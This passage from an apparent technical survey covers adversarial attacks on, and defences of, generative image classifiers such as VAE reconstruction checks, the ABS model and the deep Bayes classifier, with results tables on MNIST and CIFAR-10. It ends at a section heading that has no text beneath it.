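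In a **spoiling** attack, the classifier's label is correct, but the reconstruction is bad enough for the check to reject the input. This may be enough for an attacker who wants a system to ignore a traffic sign. Rejections usually count towards robust accuracy, so a defence could score 100% even while an attacker blocks every legitimate image.

Kos and colleagues tried an untargeted latent attack, which pushes the latent vector as far as possible from its original value. It usually failed because the objective has no limit and the image changed too much. The attack works when the change to the image is limited, as Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022) showed on an MNIST VAE in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*. The similarity between clean and attacked reconstructions was 0.70 at an L-infinity budget of 0.1 and 0.36 at 0.2. They did not set a rejection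 threshold, so the results show that the attack damages reconstructions but not how often it would cause a wrongful rejection.

None of these VAE papers tried matching. Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet used it against an autoencoder that doesn't use the label, while the reconstructive attack on capsule networks and an attack on ContraNet's latent vector use it against generators that do. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) is similar but doesn't target a check. It alters the latent vector of the VAE in the image generator Stable Diffusion and uses the decoded picture to fool classifiers. A perfect search with the same decoder would reproduce that picture exactly, but to pass a check that uses a conditional generator, the picture would have to be one the generator can draw under the wrong label.

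### Matching and spoiling in the four-pixel example

The clean image is x = (0.9, 1.1, 0.1, 0.1), the threshold on squared distance is 0.2, and the over-flexible generator for class B produces w(1, 1, 0, 0) + z(0, 0, 1, 1). An encoder now replaces the search for w and z. We assume that the two right-hand pixels are equal in every clean image. D is the third pixel minus the fourth.

Under label A, the encoder sets z to the mean of the left-hand pixels plus 3D. Under label B, it sets z to the mean of the right-hand pixels and w to 10D. The terms in D are mistakes, but D is zero in every clean image, so no test on clean images would reveal them. The attacker raises the third pixel by 0.05 and lowers the fourth by 0.05, a change with an L2 norm of 0.07.

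| Input | Label | Reconstruction | Squared distance | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (0.9, 1.1, 0.1, 0.1) | A | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.04 | accepts |
| Clean (0.9, 1.1, 0.1, 0.1) | B | (0, 0, 0.1, 0.1) | 2.02 | rejects |
| Altered (0.9, 1.1, 0.15, 0.05) | B | (1, 1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.025 | accepts: matching |
| Altered (0.9, 1.1, 0.15, 0.05) | A | (1.3, 1.3, 0, 0) | 0.225 | rejects: spoiling |

The same change works for both aims. To achieve matching, an attacker must also make the classifier output B for the altered image, and this is assumed in the table.

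A search would stop the spoiling, because under label A it finds z = 1 for the altered image, with a squared distance of 0.045, and the check accepts. It would not stop the matching, because it finds w = 1 by itself. The stricter generator for B stops the matching. It draws only z(0, 0, 1, 1), so the squared distance under B is at least 2.025 whatever value the encoder outputs.

### Encoder or search

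The triangle inequality shows why an encoder is easier to attack than a search. If d is Euclidean distance and the search always finds the best z, changing the input by δ changes the smallest distance by at most ‖δ‖₂. In the example, a spoiling attack would have to raise the distance from 0.2 to about 0.45, which takes an L2 change of at least 0.25. This limit doesn't apply when an encoder chooses z, and an L2 change of 0.07 raised the distance to 0.47.

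An encoder is also convenient to attack because computing its gradients takes only a single backward pass. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) supports this with small-scale experiments on latent diffusion models, which denoise a VAE's latent vectors instead of pixels. Projected gradient descent became much less effective when it could not use the VAE encoder's gradients.

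However, a search takes much more computation than an encoder. With Defense-GAN's 200 steps and ten starting points, each input takes 2,000 forward and backward passes through the generator, while the encoder method takes one forward pass through the encoder and one through the generator. If the search stops early or at a poor solution, the limit from the triangle inequality no longer holds, and clean inputs may also fail the check.

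Kuzina and colleagues' 2022 paper proposes a compromise, which is to start from the encoder's z and improve it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This random search follows the gradient of log p(x|z) + log p(z), so it favours latent vectors that reproduce the image and are plausible under the model. On MNIST, the method raised the similarity between clean and attacked reconstructions from 0.70 to 0.88 at a budget of 0.1, and from 0.36 to 0.76 at 0.2. Running time grew with the number of steps, and the paper tested up to 1,000.

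Kuzina and colleagues claim that the method doesn't reduce performance on clean inputs. This holds for reconstruction, where the mean squared error on MNIST fell from 579 to 478. But the accuracy of a classifier applied to the latent vectors fell from 90% to 76% on clean MNIST digits, and from 100% to 42% on artificially coloured ones. They trained that classifier on the encoder's latent vectors, which may differ from those the search returns. A reconstruction check would be less affected, since it uses only the image.

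The paper also tests an attacker who accounts for the search, and reports that attacks become much harder to construct. This attacker used only projected gradient descent, and the paper leaves stronger adaptive attacks to future work. Defense-GAN's search also resisted gradient attacks at first, so this result is weak evidence of robustness.

### Making encoders harder to fool

The alternative to a search is a more robust encoder. It should help most against spoiling, because it doesn't change what the generator can produce under a wrong label.

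Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, attribute the weakness to a lack of smoothness. If the encoder adds almost no noise, a VAE can work like a lookup table, in which neighbouring latent vectors stand for unrelated images. They trained VAEs with an extra penalty on the total correlation,

KL( q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ) )

where q(z) is the distribution of latent vectors over the whole dataset. The penalty pushes the coordinates of z towards independence, and in practice it made the encoder noisier and the latent space smoother. It also made reconstructions worse. To recover the quality, they used several layers of latent variables and let the decoder read all of them, a design they call Seatbelt-VAE.

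The strongest penalties raised the loss that the attacker was trying to minimise by a factor of about ten million. That factor overstates the improvement, because the loss compares latent distributions whose scale depends on the model. The negative log-likelihood of the target image, which is closer to what a viewer would notice, only doubled. On CIFAR-10, attacks cut the accuracy of a classifier that reads the latent vectors from 57% to 16% with an ordinary VAE, and from 48% to 39% with Seatbelt-VAE.

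Another approach, the smooth encoder, generates attacks during training and teaches the encoder to give each attacked image nearly the same latent vector as the original image. *Robust VAEs via Generating Process of Noise Augmented Data* (2024) objects that the defender must know the type of attack in advance. The attack budget seems to matter too. In results that Kuzina and colleagues reproduce from the original work, an encoder trained on coloured MNIST digits for a budget of 0.1 kept 89% accuracy at 0.1 but only 2% at 0.2. They suspect that a mistake in the original work explains the model's reconstruction error, which was about five times that of their own VAE.

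*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) disputes that robustness has to reduce image quality. It trains the encoder of an already trained VAE on adversarial examples, with an added loss term that keeps the latent vectors close to the original ones, and reports improvements in robustness and image quality.

Another option is to round the latent vector to the nearest entry in a fixed list. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) tested this on radio signals, using the autoencoder to clean a classifier's input. Accuracy stayed above 95% under small and medium perturbations, but with an ordinary VAE it fell to 54% under projected gradient descent with perturbations of up to 0.1. Rounding isn't differentiable, though, so a standard gradient attack on such a system may fail because of obfuscated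 gradients.

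## One generator per class: the ABS model on MNIST and its extension

Most of the attacks described so far exploited either the classifier that gave the final label or the encoder that chose the latent vector. The ABS model by Schott and colleagues uses neither at test time. It is a generative classifier for MNIST made of ten VAEs, one for each digit, each trained only on images of that digit. It outputs the digit whose VAE fits the input best.

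### How ABS scores an image

For each digit y, ABS calculates the score

s(x, y) = max over z of [ log p(x|z, y) − KL( N(z, σ_q) ‖ N(0, 1) ) ]

With a fixed spread σ for the decoder's errors, the first term equals −‖x − G(z, y)‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. The second term compares a bell-shaped distribution centred on z with the standard one centred on zero. Its width σ_q is fixed, so the divergence comes to ‖z‖²/2 plus a constant. It penalises latent vectors far from the origin, which are improbable under the model. With all the constants gathered into C, the score is

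s(x, y) = C − min over z of [ ‖x − G(z, y)‖²/(2σ²) + ‖z‖²/2 ]

A digit therefore scores well if its decoder can reproduce the input from an ordinary latent vector.

The latent vector has only eight numbers, which makes the search manageable. For each digit, ABS tries 8,000 random latent vectors, keeps the best one and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent. The random vectors are meant to stop the search from settling on a poor solution.

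Schott and colleagues also wanted the model to be unsure about images that look like no digit at all. They convert the scores into confidences with

p(y|x) = ( exp(α·s(x, y)) + η ) / Σ_c ( exp(α·s(x, c)) + η )

where α is a scaling factor. If η were zero, an image that fitted every digit terribly could still get a confident label, because it would fit one digit slightly less terribly than the rest. With a small positive η, the confidences even out at 10% each when all the scores are low. They set η so that the median confidence on clean test images was 0.9. This doesn't change which digit wins, so the grey image from the four-pixel example would get an uncertain label but not a rejection.

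A second version, Binary ABS, uses the same trained VAEs but at test time sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1. It also multiplies each digit's score by a constant between 0.96 and 1.06. Schott and colleagues chose these constants to improve classification accuracy, a step they call discriminative fine-tuning. Both versions label 99.0% of clean test images correctly.

### How far an attacker must move the image

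The score depends on squared distance, so it can only change gradually as the image x changes. This gives a lower bound on the size of a perturbation that could change the label. Let r be the distance from x to its reconstruction under the true digit y, and let z* be the latent vector that produces that reconstruction. Let d be the distance from x to the nearest image that the decoder for a wrong digit c can generate, and let ε be the L2 length of the attacker's perturbation.

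1. Under the true digit, the model could keep using z*. The distance would then grow to at most r + ε, so the new score is at least C − (r + ε)²/(2σ²) − ‖z*‖²/2.
2. Under the wrong digit, the distance can shrink to d − ε at best. The penalty on z can't fall below zero, so for ε up to d the new score is at most C − (d − ε)²/(2σ²).
3. The wrong digit can't win while the first of these values is larger than the second. Setting them equal and solving for ε gives

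ε = (d − r)/2 − σ²‖z*‖² / (2(d + r))

4. Repeating this for every wrong digit and taking the smallest ε gives the bound for the image. If the result is negative, the bound is zero.

The formula above for the third step follows from the paper's two inequalities. It corrects the printed formula, which does not follow from them because it lacks the square on d and a factor of 2σ².

Apart from the small correction for z*, the bound is half the difference between the two distances. In the four-pixel example, the clean image is 0.2 away from its reconstruction under A and 1.42 away from the nearest B image, so the bound is 0.61. The attacker needed a perturbation of size 0.9 to make the two classes tie. The bound is conservative because the first step assumes that the perturbation points directly away from the A image and the second assumes that it points directly at the B image, but one perturbation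 usually can't do both.

On the MNIST test set, the average bound was 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS. The best comparable guarantee at the time was 0.48, from a network that Hein and Andriushchenko trained in 2017. However, the ABS bound assumes that the search finds the true minimum distance d for every wrong digit. If the search misses a closer image, the calculated bound is too high. Schott and colleagues plausibly argue, but do not prove, that a miss is unlikely with eight smooth dimensions and 8,000 starting points.

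They also report a median L-infinity bound of 0.06, calculated pixel by pixel. In the derivation as printed, the worst possible perturbation raises the true digit's score. That can't be right, because the attacker could do better by leaving the image unchanged, so this figure deserves less trust.

### The attacks and the results

A lower bound says how small a perturbation is certain to fail. To find out how large a perturbation is enough to succeed, Schott and colleagues ran many attacks and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image:

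- Transfer attacks compute a perturbation on a substitute network and scale it until the target model makes a mistake.
- Decision-based attacks use only the label that the model outputs. One of them, the Pointwise Attack, was new. It adds random black and white pixels until the label changes, then restores the original pixels one by one for as long as the label stays wrong.
- Gradient attacks included projected gradient descent and DeepFool. For ABS, Schott and colleagues estimated the gradients numerically, by changing each pixel slightly and measuring the effect on the output.
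- The Latent Descent attack, which they designed for ABS, finds the most likely wrong digit and its reconstruction of the current image. It moves the image 1% of the way towards that reconstruction and repeats until the label changes. Two binary searches then make the perturbation as small as possible.

The table shows the combined result of all the attacks in each norm. Accuracy is the share of test images that keep their correct label under every attack within the budget, and the median is the perturbation size at which accuracy falls to 50%. No model here rejects inputs. The adversarially trained network is from Madry and colleagues (2018) and was trained on images attacked with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The thresholded network is an ordinary classifier whose input pixels are all set to 0 or 1.

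| Measure | Ordinary network | Thresholded network | Adversarially trained | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| L2: median | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| L2: accuracy at 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| L-infinity: median | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| L-infinity: accuracy at 0.3 | 0% | 64% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| L0: median | 9 pixels | 11 pixels | 4 pixels | 22 pixels | 36 pixels |
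| L0: accuracy at 12 pixels | 19% | 38% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

ABS was clearly the most robust model in L2, the norm its score is based on. It did badly in L-infinity, where an attacker may change every pixel. A change of 0.23 to all 784 pixels has an L2 length of 6.4, nearly three times the L2 median.

Binary ABS did much better in L-infinity, but a large part of that gain comes from thresholding. MNIST pixels are nearly all close to black or white, so a small change rarely moves one across 0.5. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that thresholding alone can make a simple model resist changes of up to about 0.5. Thresholding probably also makes Binary ABS weaker than ABS in L2, because an attacker can turn a black pixel white by changing it by 0.5 instead of 1. Wiyatno and colleagues add that Binary ABS can't be used on colour images.

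The L-infinity comparison also depends on the perturbation budget. The adversarially trained network is more robust at 0.3, the budget it was trained for, but Schott and colleagues point out that Binary ABS would be much more robust at 0.35.

The choice of attack affects measured accuracy just as much. In L2, projected gradient descent left the adversarially trained network with 88% accuracy, while the Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients, reduced it to 37%. The 80% for ABS isn't directly comparable with the 96.26% that Jalal and colleagues reported at the same budget, because their figure came from projected gradient descent alone.

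### Were the attacks strong enough?

Latent Descent, the attack designed for ABS, was weaker than both the Boundary Attack and DeepFool with estimated gradients. Its median L2 perturbation was 2.7, compared with 2.6 for the Boundary Attack and 2.4 for DeepFool. The gap between Latent Descent and DeepFool was much larger against Binary ABS, which kept 97% accuracy under Latent Descent at a budget of 1.5 but only 41% under DeepFool.

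Schott and colleagues acknowledge that ABS may have an unfair advantage because its structure prevents the usual gradient computation. Numerical estimates of the gradient are a reasonable substitute, but 8,000 random starting points can make them noisy. For this reason, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which compares several defences on MNIST, treats the ABS figures it copies from the original paper as upper limits on the model's robustness.

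An attacker may not need to estimate the gradient at all. If the search has found the best z, a tiny further change in z makes no difference to the score, so only the direct effect of the pixels matters. The gradient of s(x, c) − s(x, y) is then simply

( G(z_c, c) − G(z_y, y) ) / σ²

where z_c and z_y are the latent vectors that the search found for the wrong and the right digit. The attacker should move the image towards the wrong digit's reconstruction and away from the right one's. ABS computes both of these images anyway. Latent Descent does only the first half, and it gets its reconstruction from the encoder instead of the search. This may be why it did worse than the general-purpose attacks. Schott and colleagues did not test an attack that uses the full gradient with the real search, and it is an obvious gap in the evaluation.

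The designers of ABS released the trained model and invited others to attack it. No later paper appears to report a stronger attack on ABS within a fixed perturbation budget, so its robustness figures still depend on the designers' own tests. This is weaker evidence than if several groups had tried hard to break the model and failed.

### What the adversarial images look like

The smallest successful perturbations also look different for each model. With the ordinary network they are almost invisible, and with the adversarially trained network they are easy to see but make little sense to a person. With ABS, the attacked images often look like a digit halfway between the original class and the wrong one. A person might hesitate over them too, so the attacker loses most of the advantage of an adversarial example.

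Schott and colleagues also started from random noise and changed it to try to make a model at least 90% confident that it showed a particular digit. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks reached that confidence on unrecognisable images, but ABS did not.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) independently tested the same property in *Controversial Stimuli*. They took nine MNIST models and generated images that two of them labelled differently, for example as 7 and 3. Thirty people then rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary test images. ABS predicted their ratings better than any other model. A set of ten ordinary networks, each trained to recognise one digit, predicted the ratings no better than a single network, so having a separate network for each class does not by itself explain ABS's advantage.

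These results call for caution. All nine models predicted the ratings significantly less well than the other participants' average ratings did. ABS was also worse than the ordinary classifiers at predicting the ratings of the unaltered test images. The runner-up, a very simple generative model that estimates the density of each class directly from its pixels, came last when Golan and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, so success on MNIST may be weak evidence of success on photographs.

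### Keeping the label when it should change

Robust accuracy counts a model as correct when it keeps the original label, even if the perturbation has turned the picture into a different digit. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked ABS and other models by looking for small changes that alter the digit people see without changing the model's label.

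The method takes an image of one digit, such as an 8, and finds the training image of another digit closest to it after small shifts and rotations. It then copies as much of the difference as the budget allows. For L0, it divides the difference into clusters of pixels and tries copying only some of them. The researchers showed the results to 40 people and counted an attempt as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new digit. The L0 attack succeeded on 55 of 100 images, with an average change of about 26 pixels. The L-infinity attack succeeded on 21% of images at a budget of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited images by hand at 0.4, the success rate was 88%.

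The next table gives the share of relabelled images on which each model's prediction matched the new human label.

| Model | L0 | L-infinity 0.3 | L-infinity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained (L-infinity 0.3) | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Both versions of ABS did worse than an undefended network. At a budget of 0.4, Binary ABS has a robust accuracy of about 60% by the usual definition, but its labels differed from people's on 92% of these images. The pattern is consistent, though the samples are small, especially at a budget of 0.3.

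Thresholding explains the result for Binary ABS at 0.3. A person can see a new stroke with a brightness of 0.3, but the model sets it back to black before scoring the image. The ABS result probably arises because squared distance weights every pixel equally. In one example, Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. The other 764 pixels were unchanged, so the 3 decoder may still match the image better overall.

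This result shows that large L-infinity perturbations on MNIST can change an image's true class, so a high score at 0.4 isn't necessarily good. It also weakens the claim that ABS classifies digits as people do, because its labels match people's on many images optimised to fool it, but not on images in which a few pixels decide the class. The result doesn't break ABS in the usual sense, since the model wasn't made to mislabel a digit that people still read correctly.

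### The cost of one generator per class

To classify an image as one of ten digits, ABS tests 80,000 random latent vectors and takes 500 gradient steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through a decoder. The defender could decode the 80,000 vectors once and store the resulting images, but would still have to compare each input with all of them. Schott and colleagues do not report how long this takes.

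With the same settings, classifying one image among a thousand classes would require a thousand trained VAEs, 8 million random latent vectors and 50,000 gradient steps. More complex images would probably also need more than eight latent dimensions, and the same number of random points covers a space much less well as its dimensions increase. The deep Bayes classifier and diffusion classifiers avoid storing a model per class by using a single network that takes the label as an input, but they still have to score the image under every label.

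Ghosh, Losalka and Black (2018), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, avoided this cost with a single VAE for all the classes. Training gives each class its own region of the latent space, centred on a fixed point μ_y, by minimising

‖x − G(E(x) + noise)‖² + α‖E(x) − μ_y‖²

At test time, the encoder maps the input to a latent vector, and the nearest centre gives the label. The system rejects the input if the latent vector is too far from that centre or the decoder's reconstruction is too far from the input. The system is therefore a reconstruction check in which the encoder also acts as the classifier. It needs one pass through each network, however many classes there are.

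The thresholds reject few clean images. On MNIST, the system labelled 97.97% of images correctly, mislabelled 0.22% and rejected 1.81%. On SVHN, the figures were 92.80%, 4.58% and 2.62%. The system can also try to label a rejected image by searching for the latent vector that reproduces it best, starting once from each class centre. This recovered the correct label for 110 of the 181 rejected MNIST digits, although the computation needed again grows with the number of classes.

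Attacks on the encoder alone mostly led to rejection. On MNIST, the system accepted a wrong label for at most 3.89% of images attacked with the fast gradient sign method. Ghosh and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack that minimised a weighted combination of the reconstruction distance, the distance to the target class's centre and the size of the perturbation. They attacked 1,000 images each from MNIST and SVHN, targeting all nine wrong classes. Every attempt ended in a correct label or a rejection.

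As with Defense-GAN, such a low success rate is suspicious for an attack with no fixed limit on the perturbation. When Ghosh and colleagues started from random noise and dropped the penalty on perturbation size, the attack sometimes produced a legitimate image of the target class. This suggests that the attack failed elsewhere because the penalty was too strong or the optimisation got stuck. The paper describes no search over the loss weights, such as the binary search in the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the result is weak evidence of how a better attack would perform.

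### From digits to colour images

The original ABS model did not work well on photographs. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, Schott and colleagues reached only 54% accuracy on clean images, too low for robustness to be of much use. They suggested that faster and better generative models might help.

With E-ABS (2020), Ju and Wagner tried to extend the method to harder datasets. *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, a Berkeley thesis on the same problem, identifies two main obstacles. One is out-of-domain reconstruction, in which a generator is so flexible that it can produce images unlike anything in its training data. The class B generator in the four-pixel example has this fault. The ‖z‖² penalty in ABS helps only if such images require unusual latent vectors. If the class B generator can produce an A from an ordinary latent vector, the wrong class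 gets a good score with no penalty.

The thesis presents a method for reducing out-of-domain reconstruction. It reports that this method, together with other changes, extended robust generative classification from simple digits to "structured colored images". The photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet remained more difficult. Out-of-domain reconstruction also occurs on these datasets, and the thesis proposes a separate remedy.

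The other obstacle is the measure of similarity, since squared pixel distance suits centred digits much better than photographs. The thesis reports that a different metric significantly improved generative classifiers on complex images. Its last method uses randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to a classifier's input, to build a model of noisy images from an ordinary classifier. This improved the robustness of unprotected classifiers, but it relies on the kind of network that ABS was designed to avoid.

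## The deep Bayes classifier and why class-conditional likelihood fails on colour photographs

ABS stores a separate VAE for each digit and runs a long search with each one. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) proposed the deep Bayes classifier, a generative classifier that avoids both. It uses a single VAE for all the classes and replaces the search with an encoder that takes the image and a label and suggests latent vectors. This reduces memory and computation enough to try the classifier on photographs, but attackers can also try to fool the encoder.

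### Connecting the image, the label and the latent vector

A deep Bayes classifier models the joint probability p(x, z, y) of an image, a latent vector and a label. The designer can split this probability into factors in several ways, and each way needs a different set of networks. Li and colleagues compared four generative versions:

- GFZ: p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z, y)
- GFY: p(y) p(z|y) p(x|z, y)
- GBZ: p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z)
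- GBY: p(y) p(z|y) p(x|z)

In the F ("fully connected") versions, the image decoder receives both the latent vector z and the label. In the B ("bottleneck") versions it receives only z, so the label can affect the image only through z. The last letter of each name is the variable the model generates first. GFZ and GBZ start from z and use a second decoder to predict the label from it, while GFY and GBY start from the label and draw a z typical of that class. ABS has the same structure as GFY.

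Li and colleagues also built three discriminative versions for comparison, called DFX, DFZ and DBX. DFX and DBX contain the factor p(x), which is the same for every label and so cancels when the classifier compares them. An image unlike anything in the training data can therefore still get a confident label. DFZ does model the image, but it also has a network that predicts the label directly from x and z.

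### Scoring a label

The exact score for a label would add up p(x, z, y) over every possible latent vector, which would take far too long. Deep Bayes estimates it by importance sampling. For each label, it draws K latent vectors from the encoder's distribution q(z|x, y) and calculates

log p(x, y) ≈ log [ (1/K) · Σₖ p(x, zₖ, y) / q(zₖ|x, y) ]

Dividing by q corrects for some latent vectors being sampled from the encoder more often than others. With K = 10 and ten classes, classifying an image requires decoding 100 latent vectors, a small fraction of the number ABS needs. The classifier then turns the ten scores into probabilities. Because the latent vectors are sampled randomly, the same image can get slightly different scores each time.

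### Rejecting unlikely inputs

The scores also allow the system to reject inputs. Li and colleagues proposed three detectors and set each threshold to reject 5% of clean training images:

- Marginal detection rejects x if log p(x), the likelihood summed over all labels, is too low.
- Logit detection rejects x if log p(x, y) is too low for the label y that the classifier chose.
- Divergence detection compares the classifier's probabilities for x with the average probabilities for training images of the chosen class, and rejects x if they differ too much. The main version measures the difference by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

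Logit detection is very similar to a reconstruction check because it tests how well the model fits the image under the predicted label. KL detection doesn't measure the model's fit to the image, so it works with any classifier.

### Results on digits, airplanes and frogs

GFZ and GFY labelled fewer than half of the clean images correctly when trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Li and colleagues therefore tested the generative versions on MNIST and on a two-class task of telling airplanes from frogs. On the two-class task, the generative versions labelled 89% to 92% of clean images correctly, compared with 95% to 97% for the discriminative models.

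In the main tests, the attacker could differentiate through the classifier but did not know about the detectors. The table gives the share of attacked images that the classifier still labelled correctly, before any detector was applied. The momentum attack is a version of projected gradient descent that averages gradients over successive steps.

| Model | MNIST, L-infinity 0.2: PGD | MNIST, L-infinity 0.2: momentum | Airplane/frog, L-infinity 0.05: PGD | Airplane/frog, L-infinity 0.05: momentum |
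|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 37.7% | 40.4% | 67.7% | 58.1% |
| GFY | 27.4% | 30.1% | 67.9% | 59.5% |
| GBZ | 57.4% | 27.4% | 83.9% | 71.5% |
| GBY | 35.9% | 22.9% | 67.3% | 56.5% |
| DFX | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| DFZ | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| DBX | 18.3% | 28.7% | 4.2% | 6.1% |
| Network with random dropout | 12.0% | 7.2% | 19.7% | 18.7% |

The generative versions did much better on airplanes and frogs. On MNIST, GBZ was well ahead under projected gradient descent but slightly worse than the discriminative DBX under the momentum attack.

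The detectors worked on digits but hardly at all on photographs. At an L-infinity budget of 0.3 on MNIST, logit detection caught between 91% and 99% of the successful PGD attacks on the generative versions. On photographs of airplanes and frogs, at a budget of 0.05, it caught between 6% and 17%, not much more than the 5% of clean images it rejected. Li and colleagues blamed the squared pixel distance that their decoders use.

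Under the Carlini-Wagner attack with the distortion penalty at its weakest, GBZ kept 67% accuracy on MNIST and 70% on airplanes and frogs, even though the attack had no fixed limit on how much it could change an image. As with Defense-GAN, this suggests that the attack failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

Li and colleagues checked for obfuscated gradients. They transferred attacks from substitute networks and tried one that estimates gradients numerically from the classifier's scores. All of these did worse than attacks using the exact gradient, so they concluded that misleading gradients were unlikely to explain the robustness. But the check only shows that the exact gradient was more useful than the alternatives. When they averaged the attack over the model's random samples, GBZ's accuracy on MNIST at 0.2 fell from 57.4% to 35.5%, so attacks using the ordinary gradient had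 made the model look much more robust than it was.

### An attack on the classifier and detector together

An appendix to the same paper describes an adaptive attack that adds a penalty, weighted by λ, for the amount by which the detector's score exceeds its threshold. Li and colleagues ran it against GBZ with logit detection on MNIST at a budget of 0.2. The last column below is the share of images the classifier mislabelled multiplied by the share of those that the detector missed.

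| Weight λ | Right label | Successful attacks detected | Wrong label and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

Fooling the detector made it harder to fool the classifier, and Li and colleagues concluded that the attack could not break both at once. This is a fair summary of the MNIST results, though the attack there was fairly weak. The same kind of attack did much better on images of airplanes and frogs. At a budget of 0.1, GBY kept the right label on 29.2% of images, and logit detection caught only 1.8% of the misclassified ones, so about 70% of the attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues nevertheless described GBY as apparently robust to this attack, because its accuracy had not fallen further. They suspected that the attack had found a "hole" close to the real images, where the model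 assigns high probability to pictures of the wrong class.

### Moving to a classifier's features

To handle all ten CIFAR-10 classes, Li and colleagues trained the deep Bayes model to generate an image's features instead of its pixels. The features, φ(x), are the numbers that an inner layer of VGG16, an ordinary pretrained image classifier with 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, computes from the image. This replaced the model's pixel distance with a learned metric. Clean accuracy rose to 88–94%, depending on the version.

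Robustness depended on which VGG16 layer supplied the features. Under projected gradient descent at an L-infinity budget of 0.02, VGG16 alone kept 0.6% accuracy. GBZ kept 38.3% with features from the ninth convolutional layer but only 6.1% with features from a later layer, closer to VGG16's output. KL detection caught more than 90% of the successful attacks in both cases. Li and colleagues warned that an attacker with access to the whole system might find a small change that moves an image's features to those of the wrong class.

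### Taking the score apart

Tramèr and colleagues broke this defence as one of their thirteen case studies. They worked from the released code and attacked GBZ, the version that had looked most robust, with the KL detector. For each label y, the code does the following:

1. The encoder takes x and y and returns the mean and spread of a normal distribution.
2. The code draws ten latent vectors z from this distribution.
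3. One decoder turns each z into a reconstruction x*, and the other turns it into a predicted label y*.
4. Each z gets the score −‖x − x*‖² − CE(y*, y) + log p(z) − log q(z|x, y). CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the second decoder considers y unlikely.
5. The code averages the exponentials of the ten scores and takes the logarithm.

A more elaborate score is harder to attack with a standard method, because the attack has to lower several terms at once and lowering one may raise another. Tramèr and colleagues guessed that not all four terms mattered, so they compared the terms for the true class with those for the other classes. The reconstruction error and the two probability terms hardly changed from one label to another, so only CE(y*, y) made a real difference.

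GBZ's structure probably explains this. Its image decoder never receives the label, so if the encoder returns similar latent vectors for all ten labels, the ten reconstructions will be similar too. The small decoder that predicts a label from z then determines the classification, and in practice most of what made GBZ a generative classifier had little effect.

### The randomness and the final attack

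Before finding this, Tramèr and colleagues had tried running projected gradient descent for longer and with more samples, without success. Random perturbations worked better, reducing accuracy on MNIST to below 50% with a few thousand tries per image. They worked because the scores varied so much from run to run that the model mislabelled even an unaltered test image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore submit the same picture repeatedly. With a 5% chance of error on each independent try, 45 tries would produce at least one wrong label with 90% probability. Using more samples per label would reduce the problem but make the classifier slower.

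The attack used projected gradient descent to raise CE(y*, y) for the true class, averaging over 100 latent vectors instead of 10 so that the adversarial examples would work on most runs. This is expectation over transformation applied to the one term that mattered. Accuracy fell below 5% on MNIST at an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (about 0.03). The KL detector caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, although the attack was not designed to evade it.

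Getting past the detector the rest of the time took a different objective. Minimising the KL divergence directly was slow, because it requires the scores for every class, and it failed. Tramèr and colleagues then picked a clean image xₜ from another class and altered x until the second decoder's output matched its output for xₜ. On CIFAR-10, this fooled the classifier and the detector together 99% of the time. They then noticed an easier target and minimised

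‖φ(x′) − φ(xₜ)‖₂²

This needs only VGG16 and ignores the deep Bayes model completely. It succeeded every time, leaving an accuracy of 0%.

On MNIST, where there is no feature extractor, each adversarial example worked on about 90% of runs. To test whether the remaining 10% was real robustness, Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random seed for the latent vectors, which didn't change clean accuracy. They then reran the attack on CE(y*, y) and stopped as soon as the detector also accepted the image. This succeeded on every image, so the 10% was due to the model's random errors.

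On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues broke only the KL detector. Logit detection had also caught over 90% of simple attacks at this budget, but they did not test an adaptive attack on it. They left readers to find out whether their attacks would work on ABS. The attack on CE(y*, y) can't be applied to ABS directly, because ABS has no second decoder that predicts the label.

### Why a discriminative feature extractor weakens the defence

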